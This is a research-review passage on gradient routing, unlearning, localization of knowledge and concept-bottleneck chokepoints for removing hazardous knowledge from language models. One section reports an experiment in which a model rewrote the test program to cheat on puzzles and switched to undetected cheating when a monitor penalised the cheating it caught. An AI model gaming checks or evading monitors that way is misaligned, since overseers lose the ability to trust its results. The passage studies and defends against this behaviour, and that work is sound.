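Keeping the reserved part narrow can also limit how well the model learns the subject in the first place. Even before the reserved weights were deleted, the SGTM model was so poor at biology that an ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less compute. The reserved part was apparently too small, or too isolated, to learn the subject well. This is a problem only for a developer who also wants a version of the model that keeps the knowledge. With 256 reserved neurons per layer and looser masks, an ordinary model could have matched the SGTM model with 30% less compute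 before deletion and 88% less afterwards. This version was much better at biology before deletion, but the deletion removed somewhat less of that knowledge.

### Leakage from missing labels

To measure how much unlabelled text teaches the weights that remain, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They hid some of the Spanish labels and defined

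leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same Spanish loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens)

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on every token the filter misses.

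Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even with 40% of the labels missing. The reserved part stayed at one head and 64 neurons per layer, so its share of the model shrank. These results are encouraging, but even the largest model is tiny, and Spanish and English are easier to tell apart than dangerous virology and the rest of medicine.

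The researchers also looked for absorption directly, by measuring the gradients that Spanish text would produce without any masks. Relative to the size of the weights, gradients in the reserved part were much larger for Spanish than for English. In the rest of the model, they were only slightly smaller for Spanish than for English, although the leakage results suggest that this part learned very little Spanish. Gradient size therefore doesn't fully explain the effect.

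### Narrow but deep

The part of the Wikipedia model that SGTM reserves for biology is narrow in its number of weights but spread over all 16 layers. It consists of 16 heads and 1,024 neurons, which hold about 4.2 million weights, or 1.7% of the model. ROME does nearly the opposite, changing a large matrix in a single layer.

The residual stream is a good reason for the difference. If a developer reserved neurons and masked gradients only in layer 8, text on virology would still train the other 15 layers, and deleting the reserved neurons would leave whatever those layers had learned. The developer could stop virology text from training the other layers, but then layer 8 would have to hold all the new knowledge. Hochman and colleagues found that ordinary models seem to need several layers to retrieve even a single fact, so confining the knowledge to one layer would probably make the model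 worse at virology before deletion.

Comparisons between versions of SGTM give some support, mostly indirect, for covering the whole model. The trade-off between biology and other knowledge got worse when Shilov and colleagues left the MLP and attention output matrices open to biology text without deleting them afterwards, and also when they left all the attention weights open. The original form of gradient routing, which left whole layers open, did about as well as the weak filter but needed much more compute. However, it also used a different kind of mask, and none of these experiments compared one reserved layer with many while keeping the number of reserved weights equal.

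Depth also doesn't make the removable part a bottleneck for everything related to the subject. The model can still use what it learned about cells from medical articles and can still read about biology in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect that an attacker could restore some of the lost ability by supplying the information in the prompt, as with filtered models.

### GRAM and switchable subjects

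A developer may want to give a vetted laboratory access to a model's knowledge of virology and withhold it from everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces *GRAM* (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) for this purpose. In every MLP layer, GRAM adds a small MLP module for each sensitive subject beside the ordinary "core" MLP. The layer's output is the core's output plus the outputs of any modules the developer has switched on.

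During training, the text determines which parts are active:

- On virology text, the core and the virology module both help with the prediction. The module always learns from it, and the rest of the model learns from it with a fixed probability, which was 0.5 in the main experiment.
- On general text, the core always learns. With a probability of 0.2, one module chosen at random is also active and learns too, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present.

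GRAM is therefore designed to let some virology knowledge into the core, unlike SGTM. This makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but makes removal less complete.

Roland and colleagues measured performance with a *compute ratio*. This is the training step at which an ordinary model, trained on everything, first reached the tested model's loss, divided by the step at which the ordinary model reached its own final loss. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and matched the tested model's virology loss at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. The ratio does not measure the share of facts the model has learned. A filtered model can score well above zero because it also learns grammar, common words and a good deal of background from general text.

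The first experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had removable modules. The table compares GRAM with filtering, a LoRA method and MaxEnt. The LoRA method trains a model on general text alone, then trains a small add-on, or *adapter*, for each topic. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, makes a finished model uncertain about text on the topic being removed. All the figures are compute ratios, and lower is better in the last two columns.

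| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering with one training run instead of five. Brief fine-tuning almost completely undid MaxEnt's removal. In a separate experiment on these stories, the researchers varied the probability that the core learns from text on a removable topic. Raising it from 0 to 1 improved the ratio for general stories from 0.90 to 0.97 but also raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

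A more realistic test used 800-million-parameter models and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for a specialised codebase. The models were trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each subject. Each module had 640 neurons in each of the 24 layers, a tenth of the core's width. GRAM and LoRA again performed about as well as filtering before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's removal.

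This fine-tuning was a much weaker attack than the one on SGTM. It used about 0.5 million tokens on each subject, 1.3% of the amount in the full training data. The researchers expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more. Filtered models are also vulnerable to such an attacker.

### What gradient routing adds to filtering

The LoRA results suggest that gradient routing may not be needed. Training on filtered text and adding adapters later also keeps a subject in a removable part, and with complete labels it worked about as well. Roland and colleagues also tried GRAM with LoRA adapters in place of its MLP modules, and the results hardly changed, so how the removable part was trained mattered more than whether it was an MLP or an adapter.

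GRAM did better in two situations, one of which was combining subjects. With all four modules on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, whereas switching on all four LoRA adapters made the model worse at every subject. The four modules can be combined in 16 ways, and training a separate model on filtered data for each combination would take 16 runs.

The other was missing labels. In 400-million-parameter models, the researchers hid the labels on half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general text. GRAM kept every module active on it and let every part of the model learn. After the researchers removed the modules, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the other two methods. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. (They had also changed the sizes of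 the core and the modules for this test, because GRAM did not work well without that change.)

This is probably the best argument for gradient routing, since nobody has perfect labels for a real training set. But the labels in this test were missing at random, so the labelled half resembled the unlabelled half. A real classifier might miss a whole category, such as dangerous advice in casual language, and the module might then learn little from the labelled text that applies to the missed category.

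*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a case of this kind with cheating instead of knowledge. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to solve arithmetic puzzles and rewarded any solution that passed a test program, but the model could rewrite that program. A monitor caught one way of cheating and missed the others. When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to a different method and cheated on about 26% of puzzles.

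They then added two adapters to every MLP layer, one to keep and one to delete. Answers flagged by the monitor updated only the removable adapter, and other answers updated both. After deletion, the model hardly cheated. With the same two adapters but without this routing, it cheated on about 22% of puzzles.

The benefit of routing with incomplete labels is better established than its cause, which may not be absorption. While the removable adapter was in place, the model could earn its reward through the detected form of cheating, so it never learned the others. This can't be the full explanation, because the method also worked in smaller models that kept using undetected forms of cheating during training. Absorption could be the other cause, but Ward and colleagues call their own evidence for it weak. In exploratory tests, gradient sizes did not separate the two adapters as clearly as Shilov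 and colleagues had found for SGTM.

### Larger models and further training

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion. Measured by compute ratio, filtering, GRAM and LoRA all removed subjects more effectively at larger sizes. The ratio fell for removed subjects and stayed near 1 for general text. Fine-tuning also recovered less of the removed knowledge, though the amount of fine-tuning text stayed fixed while the training data grew. GRAM's score on the retained subject jumped at 5 billion parameters, but the researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients, so it isn't evidence that larger models separate subjects better.

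A falling ratio doesn't necessarily mean a safer model, because a person looking for dangerous information would care about how much the model still knows. Roland and colleagues note that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The larger models had only fallen further behind what a model of their size could have learned.

Ward and colleagues have since used gradient routing to fine-tune Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on examples of coding work. Half of the examples involved cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. When prompted to cheat, the finished model cheated on none of 99 test tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered examples cheated on about 30%. Each method had only one training run. The experiment also shows that developers can add removable parts to an existing model, but those parts hold only what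 the model learns afterward, not any virology already spread through its weights.

Nobody has yet shown that the separation lasts through the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Roland and colleagues say that such training could either strengthen or weaken the separation. If the training updates all the weights on answers about virology, the core may learn some of what the module was meant to hold. Anthropic, the AI company that collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in its production models.

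### Removing what nobody chose in advance

SGTM and GRAM both require developers to choose the sensitive subjects before training begins. If a developer discovers a year later that a model has learned dangerous information about a subject that has no module, neither method helps much. Two other approaches organise the whole training set instead.

*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) groups the training text by meaning, without human labels, and divides the model's weights into separate blocks. A small network learns which block should receive the main update from each group. Every prediction still uses the whole model. To remove an example later, the developer applies an existing unlearning method only to the block that holds it. On two standard unlearning benchmarks, this preserved more of the model's general ability than the methods it was compared with, while removing roughly as much of the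 targeted knowledge.

This approach doesn't need a list of dangerous subjects, but the developer can't cleanly remove an example by deleting its block, because the block also holds everything else in the group. The developer still has to apply an unlearning method to the block to separate the example from its neighbours, and the result may be no more durable than that method.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) divides knowledge much more finely, by the source of the text. The model has a large pool of extra neurons, and each source switches on its own fixed, pseudo-random selection of them. If the pool has 1,000 neurons and each source uses 100, two sources will share about 10 on average. There are so many possible selections that even a modest pool can serve a great many sources. To remove a source, the developer stops using its selection, which requires no change to the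 weights.

This works better for removing a publisher's articles after it withdraws permission than for removing a dangerous subject, which may appear in thousands of sources. If three sources contain the same recipe, the developer has to switch off all three. Switching off a source also leaves its knowledge in the weights, because other sources share many of the same neurons. Anyone with a copy of the weights could switch the source back on if they knew or could reconstruct its selection of neurons. With SGTM or GRAM, the developer can instead delete the reserved weights before releasing the model.

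## Experiments that fix where knowledge is stored or how much it overlaps

Gradient routing lets a developer decide in advance where a model stores knowledge of a subject. Researchers can also use it to test whether knowing the location would help an ordinary unlearning method. They can't test this on ordinary models, because nobody knows where those models store their knowledge.

If an unlearning method works no better on a carefully chosen 10% of the weights than on a random 10%, either the localization method chose the wrong weights, or it chose the right ones and the location doesn't matter. Even if the unlearning method does better on the chosen weights, the reason might be that they are easier to train. Boglioni and colleagues also cite work by Chang and colleagues in which localization methods selected largely the same neurons for different memorised texts.

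Recent experiments each control one factor that would otherwise be unknown. Some train a model to store certain facts in weights the researchers chose. Another varies how much a subject overlaps with the rest of the model's knowledge.

### A true site and a random one

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2025) first tested three existing localization methods on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which had to forget a tenth of a dataset about fictional authors. Each method ranked the models' value vectors, the vectors that individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream. The researchers then trained only the top 10% with NPO, a loss that lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten relative to the original model. In both models, training a random 10% gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than any of the three methods.

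That could mean only that the three methods are bad at localization. The researchers therefore made models in which they knew the answer:

1. They fine-tuned the whole model on the authors to be kept.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the authors to be forgotten. This was the true site.
3. They ran the same unlearning method on the true site and, separately, on an equally large random set of other value vectors.

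The researchers measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention using *extraction strength*, the fraction of an answer that a model can complete from its opening tokens. If the model needs the first 4 tokens of a 10-token answer before it can finish the rest, the extraction strength is 0.6. They blended the original and unlearned weights in different proportions to trace how retention falls as forgetting increases, then took the area under that curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

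| Unlearning method | Llama, true site | Llama, random site | OLMo, true site | OLMo, random site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

WGA lowers the probability of the answers the model is meant to forget, most strongly where the model is confident. DPO trains the model to prefer an answer such as "I don't know". The researchers also compared how much each model had forgotten by the time its general ability had dropped by 5%, and those results were equally mixed. Across both measures, the true site did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, and no difference was close to statistically significant.

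This is probably largely because an MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. Suppose a neuron at the true site adds (2, 1) to the residual stream when the model reads a question about a forgotten author. Training could set the neuron's value vector to zero, or it could make other neurons that respond to the same question add (−2, −1). Later layers would receive the same vector in both cases. Lee and colleagues tested this fairly directly by training each layer's MLP output to match that of a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. The random site could reproduce those outputs about as well as the true site.

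This extends what Hase and colleagues found for editing to a case where the location is known. But training the random site left the weights trained on the forgotten authors unchanged, so the model still contained the facts, and other weights had overridden them. The researchers ran no relearning test, so the experiment doesn't show whether unlearning at the true site would have lasted longer.

The value vectors at the true site had also helped the model learn the authors to be kept, so changing them could damage its knowledge of both groups. Knowing where the unwanted facts are may do little to protect the wanted facts if they are there too. With only five runs per comparison, the experiment could have missed a small advantage.

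### Personal data in scattered weights

In July 2026, Boglioni and colleagues released LACUNA, a set of models that keeps the two kinds of data apart more carefully. They continued training a 1-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on ordinary text mixed with personal data about 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. Three groups later supplied the forget set, and the other three supplied the retain set.

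The researchers picked individual weights at random from every layer except the last two, excluding input embeddings and normalisation weights. The forget set's weights make up 15% of the eligible weights and are therefore scattered through nearly the whole model. The masks couldn't be much smaller, because with 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough personal data to be useful.

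LACUNA lets researchers measure *localization precision*, or how well the weights an unlearning method changes match the weights that learned the data. They score each weight by how far unlearning moved it or reversed its earlier change from learning the data. Precision is the probability that a random weight inside the forget mask has a higher score than a random weight outside it. Suppose two weights inside the mask change by 5 and 1, and two outside change by 3 and 0. The inside weight changed more in three of the four inside-outside pairs, so the precision is 0.75. Changing weights without regard to the mask would give 0.5.

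They tested AlphaEdit, SimNPO (which doesn't choose a location) and two other methods:

- MemFlex uses gradients to find parts of the model where the forget and retain data pull in different directions, and updates those parts.

- OracleGrad receives the true forget mask and changes only those weights. Its loss is simple, making the forget set less likely and the retain set more likely.

The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The memory columns give the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicted correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. The last column gives the average change, in percentage points, across four general benchmarks.

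| Method | Localization precision | Data to forget | Data to keep | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +1.0 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −2.9 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −9.0 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.3 |

SimNPO made the model forget most of the data, but with almost no localization precision. Its slight preference for the correct weights wasn't specific to the forget set, since its precision rose to 0.519 when the retain set's weights also counted as correct. It seems to have changed weights trained on any personal data slightly more than other weights.

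OracleGrad's clearest advantage was that it better preserved general ability. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SimNPO lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of personal data, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5. The averages in the table are noisier, because three of the four benchmarks appear to have used only about 50 questions.

OracleGrad didn't always cause the most forgetting. For phone numbers in the larger model, it left 11.0% of tokens correct, compared with 1.1% for SimNPO. MemFlex matched OracleGrad on email addresses in that model, with 1.6% of tokens correct on the forget set and 100% on the retain set, although its precision was again 0.500. However, the average probability that the model assigned to a complete retained answer fell to nearly zero with MemFlex, while it stayed at 99.9% with OracleGrad.

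### Whether the forgotten data came back

Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned each unlearned model on questions about other invented people. They asked about each of the 100 people in the forget set up to 200 times and counted how many people's data the model revealed at least once. Models treated with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked a large share of the forget set's email addresses, SimNPO models leaked fewer, and OracleGrad models leaked the fewest. The researchers take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases knowledge, while imprecise unlearning hides it.

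There were exceptions. SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, and the researchers don't explain why. SimNPO and OracleGrad also tended to leak data about the same people, so some of the data may be hard to remove by any method.

I think this is weaker evidence for erasure than it looks. The attack reused the procedure that had originally taught the models to answer questions. That procedure trained only small adapters in the last two layers, which lie outside every mask, so OracleGrad could not have changed those layers, but SimNPO could. If SimNPO hid some data by changing them, fine-tuning them could easily have exposed the data again, whereas the attack left all of OracleGrad's changes in place. The attack also used no data from the forget set, so it doesn't show how quickly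 the models would relearn the removed facts from a few examples.

OracleGrad also used a different loss from SimNPO and updated a much smaller share of the weights. The researchers didn't test OracleGrad's loss on a random mask of the same size, a control that Lee and colleagues included in their experiment, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit came from knowing the location.

Any benefit didn't come from concentrating the knowledge in one layer. The larger model's forget mask includes hundreds of millions of weights, scattered across almost every layer with no pattern. In preliminary tests, the researchers also built masks from whole attention heads and neurons, and the models memorised about as well with these as with masks of individual weights. If precise unlearning works better, it can work on a large, scattered set of weights, as long as the developer has an exact list of them.

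### The storage site and the best place to intervene

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) kept the loss fixed and varied only where Qwen2.5-7B learned synthetic facts, either in its ordinary weights or in a LoRA adapter. A localization score that used no unlearning results distinguished the two locations with an AUROC of 0.981, which is the same kind of measure as LACUNA's precision.

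They then used NPO to remove 36 targets, trying both places for each one with the same data, number of steps and roughly 6 million trainable parameters. They scored the result as

score = gain in forgetting − damage to other abilities

Training the adapter gave the better score for 35 of the 36 targets, so a developer who always chose it would have done almost perfectly without the localization score. Training the place where the model had stored the fact gave the better score for only 17 targets, about as many as choosing at random would. The paper reports 18 matched pairs, which suggests that half the facts were stored in each place. If so, the storage site was the better choice for 17 of the 18 facts in the adapter and for none of the 18 in the ordinary weights.

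So the experiment shows that even very accurate localization can be a poor guide to where to train. It is weaker evidence about choosing between similar places, because training an adapter is quite different from training ordinary weights, and that difference seems to have mattered much more than where the facts were.

Qian and colleagues also retested LACUNA's 7-billion-parameter model with ten ways of choosing which value vectors to train. Random choice ranked ninth with NPO and last with SimNPO, so the choice of vectors mattered. The better methods can't have succeeded by picking vectors that held more of the forgotten data, because the LACUNA masks are scattered so evenly that nearly every value vector outside the last two layers has about 15% of its weights in the forget mask. They may instead have picked vectors whose neurons were more active on the forgotten questions or less active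 on others.

The best method also depended on the loss. Projected Causal ranked first of ten with NPO but eighth with SimNPO, while FILA went from eighth to second. On a dataset about invented authors, random choice ranked third of ten with both losses, ahead of most localization methods. This agrees with the first test by Lee and colleagues. It isn't clear why random choice did so much worse on LACUNA.

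These results led Qian and colleagues to choose weights by the expected effect of the update instead of by storage. For each value vector, they estimate how a small step of the actual unlearning loss would affect the data to forget, the data to keep, other protected behaviour and neutral text. Let F be the estimated gain in forgetting, R and P the estimated harm to retained and protected behaviour, and N the change on neutral text. The score is

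(F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one value vector has F = 6, a largest harm of 5 and N = 1, while another has F = 3, a largest harm of 1 and N = 1. Ignoring ε, their scores are 1 and 2. The method prefers the second vector even though the first is more closely tied to the forgotten data.

With a later revision of the choice, this approach beat three selected competitors on LACUNA under NPO and three under SimNPO. With the loss that OracleGrad uses, five of the eight competitors had higher average scores, mostly because they did much better on birth cities. The approach considers entanglement in the choice, unlike a pure storage score, but it isn't a general solution.

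### What the three experiments measured

LACUNA's results seem to favour localization, while the other two experiments seem to show that it doesn't help. These findings conflict less once we look at what the researchers compared.

| Experiment | Where the facts were | What the researchers compared | Test of durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A random 10% of value vectors | The same losses at the true site and a random site | None |
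| Boglioni and colleagues | 5% of the eligible weights per group, scattered | A method told the site with other methods using other losses | Fine-tuning on other people's data |
| Qian and colleagues | Ordinary weights or an adapter | The same loss in both places | None |

When researchers held the loss fixed, unlearning at the storage site did not consistently improve the trade-off between forgetting and damage. We would expect this if most unlearning overrides the old answer, as most editing seems to. OracleGrad's low damage in LACUNA may come partly from its loss or from the separate weights for the retained people.

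The true site may still matter for erasing knowledge. Only LACUNA tested anything like this, and its result was in the expected direction for email addresses, though with the problems described above. A more decisive experiment would apply the same loss to the true mask in one model and to an equally large random mask in the same layers of a second copy, then retrain both models on some of the forgotten people and test them on the rest. If the data came back much faster after unlearning at the random mask, that would be good evidence that localization helps erase knowledge.

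### Models with less overlap

In September 2026, Wybitul and colleagues deliberately varied entanglement, which none of those experiments did. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia text, using SGTM to direct biology knowledge into a small reserved part of each model during only the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. After training, they kept the reserved weights and tried ordinary unlearning methods, without giving the methods any information about which weights were reserved.

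They left the masked training until the end because mixing it in throughout would have made the six models too similar. Absorption would have strongly separated biology from other subjects even in the 20% model.

To check the separation, the researchers averaged each text's final-layer vectors and scaled the result to length 1, which gave one point per text. Biology texts formed one cloud of points and other texts formed another. By three standard measures, the clouds moved apart as the share of masked training grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. They also compared general texts with texts on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the training did not deliberately separate. Those clouds also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

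They then applied WGA, RMU and WDR. WDR trains on the retain set while pushing all the weights away from their original values, and never uses the forget set. For each model, the researchers measured what they call the *retain cost*, which is the rise in loss on other text at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The table compares the three or so least entangled models with the one that had no masked training.

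| Method | Retain cost on general text | Cost on related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower, with overlapping errors |

The WGA result is the strongest. With WDR, the standard errors also overlapped on general text. With RMU, the model with only 20% masked training did about as well as the least entangled ones, which doesn't fit the pattern. RMU also harmed performance on the retain data very little in every model, about a hundredth as much as WDR did, so reducing that harm fourfold might make little practical difference.

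Still, all three methods did better on the less entangled models, even though none used information about where knowledge is stored. A developer might therefore gain more by training a model so that sensitive subjects overlap less with others than by improving localization afterwards. The researchers ran no relearning test, so the results are evidence about collateral damage but not about whether the removal lasts.

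The main remaining confound is how concentrated the biology knowledge is. SGTM separates biology from other knowledge and also pushes it into the small reserved part. Biology was therefore more concentrated in the less entangled models, and either change could have reduced the harm to retained knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that changing the training procedure could have affected properties other than entanglement.

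Shilov and colleagues found that training with SGTM can also make a model worse at biology before anyone removes anything. The same rise of 0.4 in the loss may then mean something different for a model that knew a lot of biology than for one that knew less. The researchers measured every change from the model's own starting point, which is reasonable but doesn't solve this problem.

Scattered masks like LACUNA's could help test whether overlap or concentration better explains how much unlearning one subject harms others. One model could store biology in its own widely scattered weights, and another could store it in a few neurons that also serve other subjects. If unlearning biology did little harm to other subjects only in the first model, overlap would be the better explanation. If it did little harm only in the second, concentration would be.

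Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, found some support for the overlap explanation without using SGTM, though in image classifiers. When they made a classifier of handwritten digits forget the digit 9, it lost more accuracy on digits that it represented similarly to 9. They measured this drop against a model retrained without any 9s, so the drop wasn't just the effect of having less data.

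They also analysed a simple case, linear regression in which gradient ascent removes one training example. With x_f for the deleted example's features and x_q for those of an example to be kept, the extra squared error on the kept example is approximately

constant × (x_q · x_f)²

For vectors of length 1, a kept example with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the deleted one has 16 times as much extra error as an example with a similarity of 0.2, since 0.8²/0.2² = 16. The product x_q · x_f has much the same role here as k^T C^-1 q has in the algebra of ROME, where k^T C^-1 q measures how far an edit to one fact disturbs another.

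Fine-tuning on the retain set may not fully repair this damage. In a related model that unlearns by training on random labels, Dolgova and Stich proved that this fine-tuning can restore correct predictions on every retained training example but still leave errors on other inputs close to the deleted ones. A developer who tests only on the retain set could therefore miss the damage that entanglement causes.

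### Locations that change during training

Even a correct location can become outdated, because most localization methods examine the model only once, before unlearning or fine-tuning changes its weights. *Navigating by Old Maps* (May 2026) tested how much this matters for circuits by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on a range of tasks and repeatedly extracting each task's circuit during training.

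They measured movement by the *circuit distance*, the sum of the absolute changes in each connection's effect on the output. They estimated these effects by intervening on the connections between components. If two connections have effects of 0.5 and 0.1 before training and 0.2 and 0.3 afterwards, the distance is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

Circuits moved in every task, even when the model answered every training example correctly at the start. Connections in attention layers generally moved much more than those in MLP layers. On the paper's scale, the distances for induction, a pattern-copying skill, were 1.65 for attention layers and 0.84 for MLP layers. The distances for a dataset of facts were smaller, at 1.15 and 0.46, so knowledge seems to stay in place better than skills do.

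In a test on arithmetic, the researchers trained either the 800 components in the original circuit or 800 random ones, while also trying to preserve performance on science questions. Both did better than training the whole model, but the located components had no real advantage over the random ones, so the benefit seems to have come from training fewer components. The located set did better than the random one only when it included nearly 80% of the components and so was hardly localized.

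Localization did slightly better when the target was knowledge. On hazardous biology questions, training the located components left the model wrong 73.6% of the time, against 71.6% for random components and 68.5% for the whole model. Guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. Accuracy on the material to be kept was 45.7% for the located components, 44.1% for random components and 46.7% for the whole model. For induction, the located components beat the random ones by less than one point on both measures.

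To test whether movement was the cause, the researchers fine-tuned a whole model on arithmetic, found its circuit afterwards, then went back to the original model and trained only those components. This improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions, which supports the claim that the original circuit was out of date. The method isn't practical, because finding out which components to train requires a full training run.

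A developer could also change which weights to target partway through unlearning. Qian and colleagues tried this by pausing late in a run, replacing up to 10% of the selected value vectors and checking whether the result improved. On LACUNA, this raised the average score by less than 0.5% with each of three losses, and even the best of the replacements they considered would have raised it by less than 1%. They never tried a completely new selection, which might produce larger gains. But at least for factual knowledge, the initial choice of weights seems to matter much more than updating that choice later.

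## Building a point that safety-relevant computation must pass

Editing, unlearning and steering have to work with the structure that training produced. A developer could instead build a *chokepoint*, a bottleneck designed so that a computation must pass through it and people can inspect it. Suppose a shop's AI assistant can pay refunds only by writing the amount in a field that a separate program reads. The shop can then block every refund above $500 without understanding anything else about the model.

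This works because the important quantity is a single number that everybody knows how to read. It is harder to build a chokepoint for a judgement such as whether a request is part of an attempt to make a weapon. It would need five properties:

1. No route around it. If the same information can reach the output another way, the contents of the chokepoint don't determine what the model does.
2. Readable contents. People, or a program they trust, must be able to tell what the contents mean.
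3. Enough capacity. If the chokepoint can't carry what the task needs, the model gets worse and its developer has a reason to open another route.
4. No training pressure to disguise the contents. Rewarding a model for contents that look harmless can teach it to write harmless-looking contents.
5. Protection against removal. A safeguard that someone can delete without harming the model protects little once they hold the weights.

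### How much a chokepoint can carry

The third requirement conflicts with the first two, and some arithmetic shows how badly.

| Channel | Calculation | Most it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one position, 4,096 numbers of 16 bits | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 bits |
| 1,000 yes-or-no concepts | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 bits |
| Unlabelled side channel, 64 numbers of 16 bits | 64 × 16 | 1,024 bits |
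| One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 | log₂ 128,000 | About 17 bits |

These are upper limits, and real models use less because later layers hardly respond to the smallest digits. Still, replacing the full vector with 1,000 concepts cuts the limit by a factor of about 66. A developer might add a side channel to recover some of the lost accuracy. A side channel of 64 numbers would be a sixty-fourth as wide as the original vector, but it could hold more information than all the concepts together.

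The concepts themselves can also carry information beyond their labels. If the model passes on a 16-bit score for each concept instead of a yes or no, the limit rises to 16,000 bits, and the labels account for only 1,000 of them.

A chokepoint doesn't have to carry the whole task, though, since a gate that only allows or blocks an answer needs one bit. Developers can therefore try to force all of the computation through a chokepoint with readable contents, or force only the safety decision through it and leave the rest unrestricted.

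### Concept bottleneck models

The best-developed attempt to force all of a model's computation through one point is the *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One network scores an input on concepts that people have named, and a second network predicts the answer from those scores. A bird classifier might first score "black wings" and "medium-sized", then use the scores to choose a species. Training penalises wrong concept scores as well as wrong answers. A user can also correct the scores. If a radiologist raises the score for bone spurs on an X-ray, for example, the second network updates its answer.

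The design costs accuracy when the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition for a complete list as

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

where X is the input, C the concepts and Y the answer. It means that once we know the concepts, the input gives almost no further information about the answer. Real lists rarely meet this condition. If nobody thought to include "scales", for example, the model will have trouble recognising reptiles. In tests on bird photographs, shortening the list did most harm to the models that kept unlabelled information out of their concept scores.

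### Leakage through concept scores

Ordinary training gives a model a reason to put such information into the scores. Suppose two equally common species both have black wings. The first network could write 0.8 for one species and 0.9 for the other. A person would interpret both as "yes", but the second network could use the difference to identify the species. Researchers call this *leakage*. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

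leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the answer, c the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the scores, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example, knowing that the wings are black leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species, and knowing the score leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage using concepts unrelated to the answer. A model that passed on scores for these concepts still reached high accuracy. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected for unrelated concepts.

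A low leakage score doesn't show that a chokepoint works. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) separates leakage into extra information about the answer and extra information about other concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied measures of both kinds to four designs. For information about the answer, a standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the answer directly from the image, so the computation doesn't go through its concepts.

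Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. If the list of concepts is incomplete, unlabelled information can keep the model accurate, and with suitable training the model still responds properly when a user corrects a concept. This is a good argument for the radiologist, who wants a better diagnosis, but it helps an auditor much less, because a model can respond well to corrections and still carry information the auditor would want to know about. The main safety objection is that leaked information can support shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't try to refute this, and treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks.

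### Side channels

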